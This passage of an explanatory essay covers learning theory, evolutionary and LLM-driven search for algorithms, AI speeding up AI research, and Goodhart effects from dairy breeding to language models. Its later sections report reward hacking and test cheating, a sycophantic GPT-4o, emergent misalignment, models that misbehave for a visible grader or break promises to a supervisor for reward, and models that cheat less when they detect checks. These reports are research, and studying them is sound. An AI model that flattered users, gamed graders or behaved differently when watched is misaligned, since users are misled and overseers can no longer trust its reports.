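Simon and colleagues take results like these as signs that a general theory is coming. They call it *learning mechanics* and compare it to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule. The theory would start from the update rule and predict measurable quantities such as the loss, the path of training and the broad form of what a network learns.

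Part of their case rests on simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. For instance, if every layer only multiplies and adds, and the starting conditions are right, the equations show that the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple things before complicated ones. They also argue that networks with different designs come to represent things in similar ways, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text. If that holds generally, researchers would not need a new theory for each network. However, the degree of similarity depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

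Simon and colleagues also address the objection that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that the most interesting networks are recent, that many more people are now studying them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Others doubt that theory can extend from toy models to a large language model. Simon and colleagues respond that partial theories are already useful, as μP shows, even though nobody can calculate a whole language model from first principles.

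Another objection is that the theory would describe neural networks at the wrong level. People want to know what a model can do and what its goals are, and they may never learn this from equations about its parameters. Simon and colleagues accept that such questions need their own methods. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. To critics who say that the real mystery is the structure of language and images, they reply that researchers need a theory of the data as well as a theory of learning.

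The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think that human experts will probably stay involved, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves. The first point is a guess about how fast AI will improve at research, but the second would hold even if that guess were wrong.

These replies make a good case that a theory is possible and worth having, but they are weaker evidence that builders need one to make progress. Most of the examples explain something that already worked or make tuning more efficient, and Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

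### The case that practice will stay ahead

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University doubts that theory will ever catch up with practice. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) begins with a remark by researchers at Anthropic, who compared themselves to people who understand flight as well as the Wright brothers did but already fly jumbo jets. Cheng then offers a proof that the gap is permanent. If people could fully explain a large language model, they could write down a complete set of readable rules for what it does. Those rules would be an *expert system*, the kind of AI that programmers in the 1980s built from rules supplied by human specialists. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no set of readable rules can capture everything a language model does.

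The weak step in the argument is the comparison with expert systems. Expert systems in the 1980s were limited because people had to think of the rules and write them by hand. A set of rules that reproduced a language model's behaviour would, by definition, be as capable as the model. It might be far too long for anyone to read, which would be a serious obstacle, but the failure of much smaller sets of rules does not prove that it can't exist.

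Cheng also sets a higher standard for explanation than most theories meet. Thermodynamics sets a limit on the efficiency of a steam engine without describing the movement of every molecule, and an engineer who knows that limit understands something important. Cheng accepts that researchers can gain this kind of partial understanding and thinks it is valuable for safety. His proof is therefore compatible with most of what Simon and colleagues hope to achieve.

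Cheng's historical argument is better. Around 1950, Claude Shannon was already measuring how well people could predict the next letter of a text. Yet Cheng says no one knew from theory that a network trained to predict text on a huge scale would also learn to reason and hold a conversation. People discovered this by building such networks. Cheng concludes that for systems of this kind, practice comes before theory and may always do so.

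The first half of that conclusion fits the record of neural networks so far. The second half is a forecast, and the history of the steam engine shows why it is uncertain. Watt, whom Cheng cites as someone who didn't wait for theory, improved the engine before thermodynamics existed, but engineers later used thermodynamics to work out which further improvements were possible. Simon and colleagues name an equally demanding goal for their own field, which is to calculate the exponents of a scaling law from the data and the design of a network before anyone trains it.

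## Programs that search for better algorithms and designs

Researchers still choose most changes to a neural network themselves and then test them. A program can also choose the changes. Engineers tried this on electronic circuits long before language models existed.

### A circuit that nobody designed

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a physical chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset at any time. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

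An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and no parts outside the chip. The circuit could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second. One cycle of the slower tone lasts roughly 200,000 times as long as that reaction, and many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. To make the other 49, the program chose parents with a preference for high scores, often spliced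 two parents together, and flipped two or three bits in each new string. Each circuit took about five seconds to test, so the full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

Designing the score took more thought than designing the search. Earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. A score based on average voltage rewards partial success, like the clicks of Simon's faulty safe. Thompson also had to adjust the score so that circuits that merely copied their input to their output got zero, because the population otherwise got stuck at this local optimum.

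The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. By generation 650 the output clearly differed between the tones, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared from it.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze cells at constant values and left them frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

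Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out more of the circuit's behavior. When the incoming wave goes high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 billionths of a second and stays inactive until the wave drops. Within 200 billionths of a second after the drop, the output correctly reflects how long the wave was high, although they could not measure anything in the circuit that tracked the time. A simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the wave. The unconnected cells lay next to sensitive signal paths and seemed to fine-tune the delays.

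An unconventional circuit might run well for hours and then misbehave, which a five-second test would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell's analysis, though incomplete, showed that this circuit returns to the same state in every cycle, so they could conclude that such a failure was very unlikely.

### Making a circuit work elsewhere

The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had gone through during the search. The output began to flicker for one tone when Thompson cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, and for the other when he heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb. The boundary between "low" and "high" tones drifted with temperature until it came too close to one of the two test tones. A well-known retelling in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes the circuit as working only at the laboratory's temperature, which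 makes the failure sound more abrupt than it was.

When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. A different member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Other groups had similar trouble. The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) changed frequency with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a 2002 experiment in which swapping transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent.

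All of this happened because a design that relied on a quirk of one chip scored just as well as a design that didn't. Human designers avoid the problem by following rules, such as treating every signal as either on or off and letting parts interact only in a few permitted ways. These rules exclude most possible circuits, including many efficient ones, but they let an engineer predict that a design will work on any chip that meets the specification.

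*Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) proposed making robustness part of the search instead. Thompson and Layzell did this in an experiment published in 2000, described in detail in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009). They ran each candidate circuit on four chips kept under different conditions and gave it the score from the chip on which it performed worst. The resulting circuit worked on all four chips, ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output, and still worked at −50 °C.

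The circuit evolved to work on several chips was also much easier to explain. It worked in a standard digital simulation, and its central mechanism needed only three cells. A circuit that has to work on several different chips can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them, so ordinary models are more likely to describe it. However, the candidates in this experiment could also use a steady clock signal, which the 1996 circuit did not have, so testing on several chips may not be the only reason the result was easier to explain.

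Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory instead repeated the search whenever conditions changed. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) reports that this restored the function of circuits that had failed in the heat, at temperatures up to 280 °C. The method works only if the equipment can still measure its own performance in the field.

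The manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip soon after his experiments, and later FPGAs used undocumented or encrypted settings. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) revived the method in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, after others had worked out the settings of a newer chip. They loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles a second.

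### AlphaEvolve, where a language model proposes the changes

Thompson could flip bits at random because no setting would damage his chip and every setting produced some voltage to measure, but random changes to ordinary computer code mostly produce programs that don't run. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gets its changes from a language model instead.

The user supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that returns one or more numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the loop that follows:

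1. The system picks a program to modify from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with a description of the task.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the test.
5. It stores the new program in the database with its score, and starts again.

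AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini, a fast one for large numbers of suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. It runs easy tests first, so that bad programs don't use up time on the hard ones. A few thousand suggestions are typically enough, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Because AlphaEvolve needs so few suggestions, a user can spend 100 hours of computing time testing each one.

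AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the computation in running a neural network. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers the standard way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on a 4 × 4 grid if it is applied first to the grid's four 2 × 2 blocks and then within them, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve produced a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

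Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works on blocks of numbers. A grid with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided into four rows and four columns of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way, for six rounds in total. The number of multiplications therefore falls to (48/49)⁶, or 88 percent, of what Strassen's method uses. In practice, the extra additions and the movement of data can easily cancel this saving.

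AlphaEvolve reached the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes took 15 mutations and affected, among other things, the program's starting values and loss function. The improved program then found the method, which anyone can check with algebra.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent.

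The gains in Google's own computing came from less glamorous changes. The figures below are the company's own, from its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) and Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| How data centres assign jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
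| A piece of matrix-multiplication code used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut training time by about 1% |
| How the Spanner database reorganises stored data | 20% less extra writing |
| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days' work instead of months |

The second row shows why a large local gain can make little difference overall. If speeding up this code by 23 percent saves 1 percent of training time, the code must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time, and even making it infinitely fast would save no more than that. Still, 1 percent of a very large training bill is a lot of money, and gains from many pieces of code add up.

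*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind, developed outside Google, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### A learning rule that a network produced

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to earn more. Researchers normally write the learning rule that determines these adjustments. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to determine them instead.

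The network takes in an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers let many agents learn from these targets in many environments. They then used gradients to adjust the network so that agents trained by it would earn more reward. This search therefore used gradients as well as scores, while Thompson's used only scores.

One version, which learned from 57 Atari video games, scored 13.86 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. That beat every rule people had designed for this benchmark. It also did well in games it had not learned from, and a version that learned from 103 environments did even better. As with Thompson's four chips, testing under more varied conditions gave a result that transferred better.

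A conventional rule might have the agent predict how much reward is still to come. Here the researchers let the training process determine what the agents should predict. When they examined the predictions afterwards, they found information about large upcoming rewards and about how varied the agent's own choices would soon be. They had a better rule before they knew this, and they can still only partly describe how it works.

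### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody managed to build a practical one, because such proofs are extremely hard to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test, the same trade LeCun defended in 2017.

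todayheadline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here* describes a coding agent that changes its own code. The agent is a program that gives a language model tools and instructions for working on software, and the language model itself stays the same. The agent attempts a set of programming tasks, reads the logs of its attempts, then proposes and makes one change to its code. The new version then takes the same test. Any version that still works goes into an archive, even if it scores below its parent, and the next change can start from any version in the archive. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, another coding test, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

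The archive is meant to keep the search from getting stuck at local optima. Gains were smaller when the researchers always built on the latest version instead, and also when the original agent made all the changes. The second result suggests that agents that had become better at coding had also become better at improving agents. Coding agents are a favourable case, though, because improving one is itself a coding task. Newer language models have since passed 50 percent with quite simple programs around them, so much of an agent's ability evidently comes from the language model, which this method does not change.

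The rules for keeping the archive and picking parents were fixed, but later systems have loosened them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do instead of by its own score. Suppose one agent solves 40 percent of the tasks but none of its descendants gets past 42 percent, while another solves 35 percent and has descendants that reach 55 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would rate the second agent higher, even though the first has the better score.

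### How much the proposer knows

Thompson's program contained no knowledge of electronics, whereas AlphaEvolve's suggestions come from a model trained on a vast amount of human code and on people's explanations of it. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model has to improve a program that recognises images. It proposes a larger network and a different optimizer. The reason given for the new optimizer is that it is "generally a better choice", the kind of rule of thumb a human practitioner might offer. Whether or not the model understands anything, the search draws on a good deal of human experience.

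In 2022 Joel Lehman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, estimated how much this experience matters by comparing a language model's edits with the random edits of ordinary genetic programming. They put errors into a small working program and tested how often a single edit repaired all of them. As they added errors, the success rate of random edits fell sharply, while the language model's fell much more slowly. If a random edit has one chance in a thousand of fixing any given error, it has one chance in a billion of fixing three at once, but a model that identifies the program's purpose can often fix all three together.

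Such a search can work without a language model. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced AutoML-Zero, which started from empty programs and built them up through random changes, using only basic mathematical operations. It found small neural networks trained by gradient descent, which human researchers had taken decades to develop. It tested thousands of programs a second on every processor core, which was possible because the problems were simple. AlphaEvolve would make no progress if its programs failed as often on problems where one test can take 100 hours of computing.

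Removing the evolutionary loop also worsened AlphaEvolve's performance on the problems Novikov's team tried. In that test, the language model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. Versions with a weaker language model or less background information in the prompt also did worse. Both the model's knowledge and the record of what has worked therefore contribute, at least on those problems.

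This fits Simon's view that knowledge reduces the number of trials. It also limits AlphaEvolve's value as evidence for improvement without understanding. Engineers can use it without a causal model of the improvement they are looking for, and Google put one of its circuit designs into a chip even though the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design counterintuitive. But unlike natural selection, the search drew on the written work of many people who understood code.

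### When there is no good score

Novikov and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve can't take on tasks that require manual experiments, because it needs an automatic test. It has succeeded in fields where a computer can check an answer, for example by counting the multiplications in a method or timing a program.

Testing a design on only some cases may not be enough. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has 64 possible input combinations. When they tested candidates on only some of these, the search did not produce circuits that were right for all 64, even when they drew a new sample in every generation. Partial testing worked better for circuits that compute square roots, where the omitted cases affected only the last digits. Testing every combination is impractical for large circuits, since a circuit with 80 inputs would take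 about 38 billion years to check at a million combinations a second.

People can sometimes build a score where none existed, but it is slow work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve. They spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it towards valid answers, and often they discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the results. (Programs also exploit flaws in their scores, which is a large subject of its own.)

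AlphaEvolve can use a second language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple a program is, but the result is only as reliable as the grader. According to Playtech, Google DeepMind's 2026 system Dream-RSI deals with tests that take a lot of resources to run. It builds a simulator from the records of earlier searches, then tries thousands of search strategies in it. A strategy may depend on features that only the simulator has, which is the same kind of problem Thompson met with his chip.

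### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research includes many tasks whose results are easy to score, such as making code faster, and others whose results are hard to score, such as deciding which line of work to pursue. Automating the easily scored tasks may therefore speed up research as a whole much less than one would expect. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time between an idea and a result, and AI reduces that time to zero, the whole process becomes only 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70 percent takes as long as before.

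Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model is consistent with this. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, yet the report found no significant overall speed-up of AI research. The share of code changes handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, but people still had to contribute to about 88 percent. People also remained essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

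This finding rests partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, and people can be poor judges of their own speed. In 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random subset. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved too much since then for the slowdown to be a guide to 2026, but people could still overestimate or underestimate how much AI speeds them up.

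The report also used an index of Gemini's abilities based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, which is 30 percent faster. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few months of data can't rule out a real acceleration of that size. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

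Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* summarises a Financial Times interview in which he attributed faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change. He gave no figure for the effect of self-improvement, so his remark is weaker evidence than a report with measurements, even imprecise ones. Still, AI could have become much more useful between the two statements, since Google released several models in that time.

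Figures from other laboratories mostly describe how the work is divided. Xataka reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's software. Google DeepMind had a slightly lower share and no measurable speed-up, so we can't tell from this figure how much sooner Anthropic finishes a model. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report in October 2026. Those staff expected full recursive self-improvement to begin in 3 to 12 months, or between January and October 2027.

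## What changes unnoticed when only a score is improved

Thompson's program selected circuits only for telling two tones apart, but the resulting circuit also came to depend on the temperature of its chip. Animal breeders knew of a similar problem long before. Darwin warned that anyone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal, through what he called "the mysterious laws of correlation". Breeders now call this a *correlated response*, a change in an unselected trait caused by selection on another trait.

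### How selecting for one trait moves another

Correlated responses happen mostly because one gene can affect several traits. Suppose a gene makes a cow put more of her energy into milk, which leaves less for getting pregnant. A farmer who breeds from the cows with the highest yields makes that gene more common. The herd then becomes less fertile, although the farmer never chose a cow for being infertile.

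In 1979 the American biologist Russell Lande published a form of the breeder's equation that covers several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β is a gradient, like the one in neural network training, and lists how steeply an animal's relative number of offspring rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A trait's variance measures how much animals differ in it because of their genes. The covariance of two traits is negative if genes that raise one tend to lower the other.

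For two traits, the equation becomes

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is −0.4, and the breeder selects only on the first trait, with a strength of 0.5. Then

Δz₁ = (1 × 0.5) + (−0.4 × 0) = 0.5

Δz₂ = (−0.4 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = −0.2

The second trait falls by 0.2 in each generation without anyone selecting against it. If G stayed the same for ten generations, the average animal's genetic value for that trait would be lower than that of about 98 percent of the original herd.

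The breeder can stop the fall by also selecting for the second trait, with a strength of 0.2. Its change is then −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, and the first trait rises by 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42. Protecting the second trait costs about a sixth of the gain in the first. (It costs more in practice, because a breeder who looks at two traits can't be as choosy about either.)

Breeders can estimate G from pedigrees, for instance by checking whether bulls whose daughters produce a lot of milk also have daughters that are slow to conceive. This requires records of both traits, but breeders can do it without identifying any genes.

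Training a neural network has side effects for a similar reason, because different behaviours depend on the same parameters. In the earlier two-parameter network, the training step that improved the prediction for x = 2 also moved the prediction for x = −2 from −1 to −2.2, even though the training data included no example for x = −2.

### Milk and fertility in Holstein cattle

American dairy farmers found that breeding cows for higher milk yield also reduced their fertility. Between 1964 and 2004, the average yearly yield of a US Holstein cow rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). By 2004, a cow also took about 30 days longer to conceive.

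Feeding and housing changed in those years too, so the national figures alone can't show that breeding was responsible. But since 1964 the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same management as a line selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line but followed the national trend in the selected one. Ma and colleagues later compared the animals' DNA and estimated that selection had altered about 40 percent of the genome. The altered regions contained 198 genes with known links to fertility, and variants in those regions that raised milk yield were more likely than usual to lower fertility.

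Breeders had started to repair the damage long before anyone did this analysis. They rank bulls by an index, a weighted sum of estimates for several traits, and the US Department of Agriculture has changed the weights repeatedly. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, gives the history:

| Index introduced in | Milk, fat and protein | Length of productive life | Udder health | Cow fertility | Other traits |
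|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 6% | – | – |
| 2000 | 62% | 14% | 9% | – | 15% |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 18% |

The *daughter pregnancy rate*, the fertility measure added in 2003, is the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in a 21-day period. Genetic change had lowered it by one point during the 1990s, equivalent to about four more days before conception. VanRaden expected the new index to raise it by one point over the following decade, while milk yield continued to rise by 1,082 kg, almost as much as the 1,092 kg gained in the 1990s.

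Fertility did recover, but the new weight doesn't explain all of the recovery. *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era* (Peñagaricano, Schlesser and Sterry) dates the end of the decline to the mid-2000s, but a geneticist interviewed by Ag Proud, a farming magazine, puts the turning point at 2000, three years before fertility entered the index. Productive life had been in the index since 1994, which probably helped, because farmers tend to get rid of cows that don't conceive. Farms also got better at timing insemination. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that observed pregnancy rates have risen more since 2000 than the genetic estimates have.

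Scandinavian breeders had included fertility and health in their breeding indexes for decades. Between 1985 and 2005, dairy fertility declined around the world, but several measures of it stayed roughly constant in the Norwegian Red breed, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*.

Recent American figures are mostly good. CDCB's *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025), from the council that now runs the national evaluations, compares Holsteins born in 2020 with those born in 2015. The younger cows should pass on 752 pounds more milk to their daughters, and those daughters should conceive slightly more often per insemination. Yet the estimate for daughter pregnancy rate fell by 0.21 points. This may be partly because the measure counts the days from calving to conception, and farmers now often wait longer to breed a cow that is still milking well, which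 makes her look less fertile than she is. Also in 2025, the council cut the weight on daughter pregnancy rate from 4.1 to 2.1 percent and raised the weight on cows' conception rate from 1.0 to 1.8 percent.

So breeders could correct an unwanted change by measuring it and adding it to the score, without knowing why heavy milkers conceive slowly. But fertility was an easy trait to think of, because farmers notice when a cow fails to get pregnant, and national indexes still didn't include it until 32 years after the first one. Veterinary costs also rose in selected Holsteins, and Ma's team suspects that their immune systems had become weaker. A change that shows up only as slightly higher bills for many different illnesses is much harder to add to an index, because someone first has to work out what to measure.

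### Two ways to be misled by a score

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to manage the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

People apply the law to two failures that need different remedies. In the first, the score stops tracking the goal. NIST, the American standards institute, has found AI agents passing software tests with information they were not supposed to have, which raises their scores but not their skill at fixing software. The remedy is a better test. In the second, the score still tracks the goal, but something else changes. Holsteins did give more milk, but their fertility fell. Measuring milk more accurately would not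 have revealed this, so the remedy is to measure other things too.

A score can become a less reliable measure of its goal even when nobody cheats. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus luck, and the two vary equally. Then, on average, only half of the winner's lead is real, just as lambs inherit only part of their parents' advantage in wool. If the candidates can also influence the score directly, as an agent can by finding the answers, the real part of the lead may disappear.

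### Correlated responses in neural networks

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that a side effect can be large even when the reward is entirely correct. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for right answers. Except in one set of runs without hints, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run.

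After 100 updates, the researchers asked each run's model 512 questions, once with each of two different wrong hints, to see whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models from the runs where at least half the hints had been right followed almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, hints had almost no effect by the end. Nobody had rewarded agreement with the user, but training made it more common where it coincided with right answers often enough.

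To keep account of such changes, the team used an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. For a trait of the written answers, it is

change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much of the trait an answer shows and ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and one update makes each of those 10 percent more likely and each of the others 10 percent less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so flattering answers rise from 50 to 55 percent of the total.

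The equation must hold by definition, so its close match with the measurements mainly confirms that the team sampled enough answers. The equation also describes only changes that have already happened. Soubki and colleagues say that forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions about how the covariance changes. Lande's equation has the same weakness over many generations.

#### A chatbot that flattered its users

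On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic and that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured flattery, and it released the update based on the test and trial results.

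Both of Goodhart's failures seem to have happened here. A thumbs-up stopped being a good sign of a helpful answer once the model was trained to get more of them, and flattery increased without appearing in any of the scores. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its approval process, a remedy much like the dairy breeders'. The company noticed within days because millions of people could see the problem for themselves.

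#### From insecure code to bad advice

In other cases the trait that changes has no obvious connection to the training. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the retrained model's answers were hostile or dangerous, while the original model gave no such answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the retrained model advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

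They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for insecure code to use in a security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The most likely explanation is that, in the text the network first learned from, secretly harming someone goes together with many other kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening one strengthened the rest.

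Later work shows that these links between traits vary a good deal. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in late 2025 that when a model learned to cheat on its coding tasks, its scores for several unrelated kinds of misbehaviour rose at the same time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of this spread, although the model still cheated. In August 2026 another Anthropic team trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst-designed tasks the team could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, this model cheated readily but was no worse than the ordinary one at refusing to help with a terrorist plot. However, when researchers presented a request as a graded task with a visible grader, they could get the model to misbehave in ways it otherwise refused.

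A G table measured in one breed of cattle may be wrong for another. Similarly, it seems that findings from one language model may not hold for another. Nobody could have predicted Hacker Opus's behaviour from the 2025 experiments alone.

### Models that try to please the grader

Hacker Opus behaved differently when it expected a grade, which suggests that training can teach a model to aim at the grade itself. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good work, a model that aims for a high grade behaves the same as one that aims to do the task well.

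*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate them. The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. According to one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

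| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A preference for finishing tasks can't explain this, because the late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed honesty would earn the reward.

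The researchers also tested harmless coding-style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so it had not just become more suggestible. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

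These results may not apply to all reinforcement learning. The upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. OpenAI probably trained o3 for much longer and on more kinds of tasks, but no experiment has shown that this explains the difference.

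Researchers also count how often models cheat, but the counts are harder to interpret. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) classes a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A second language model checks the full record of the first one's reasoning and actions. This check can miss cases, so the institute treats its cheating rates as lower limits. A low rate also doesn't show why a model rarely cheats. Its developers may have removed the behavior, or the model may cheat less when it detects signs that it is being checked.

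### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

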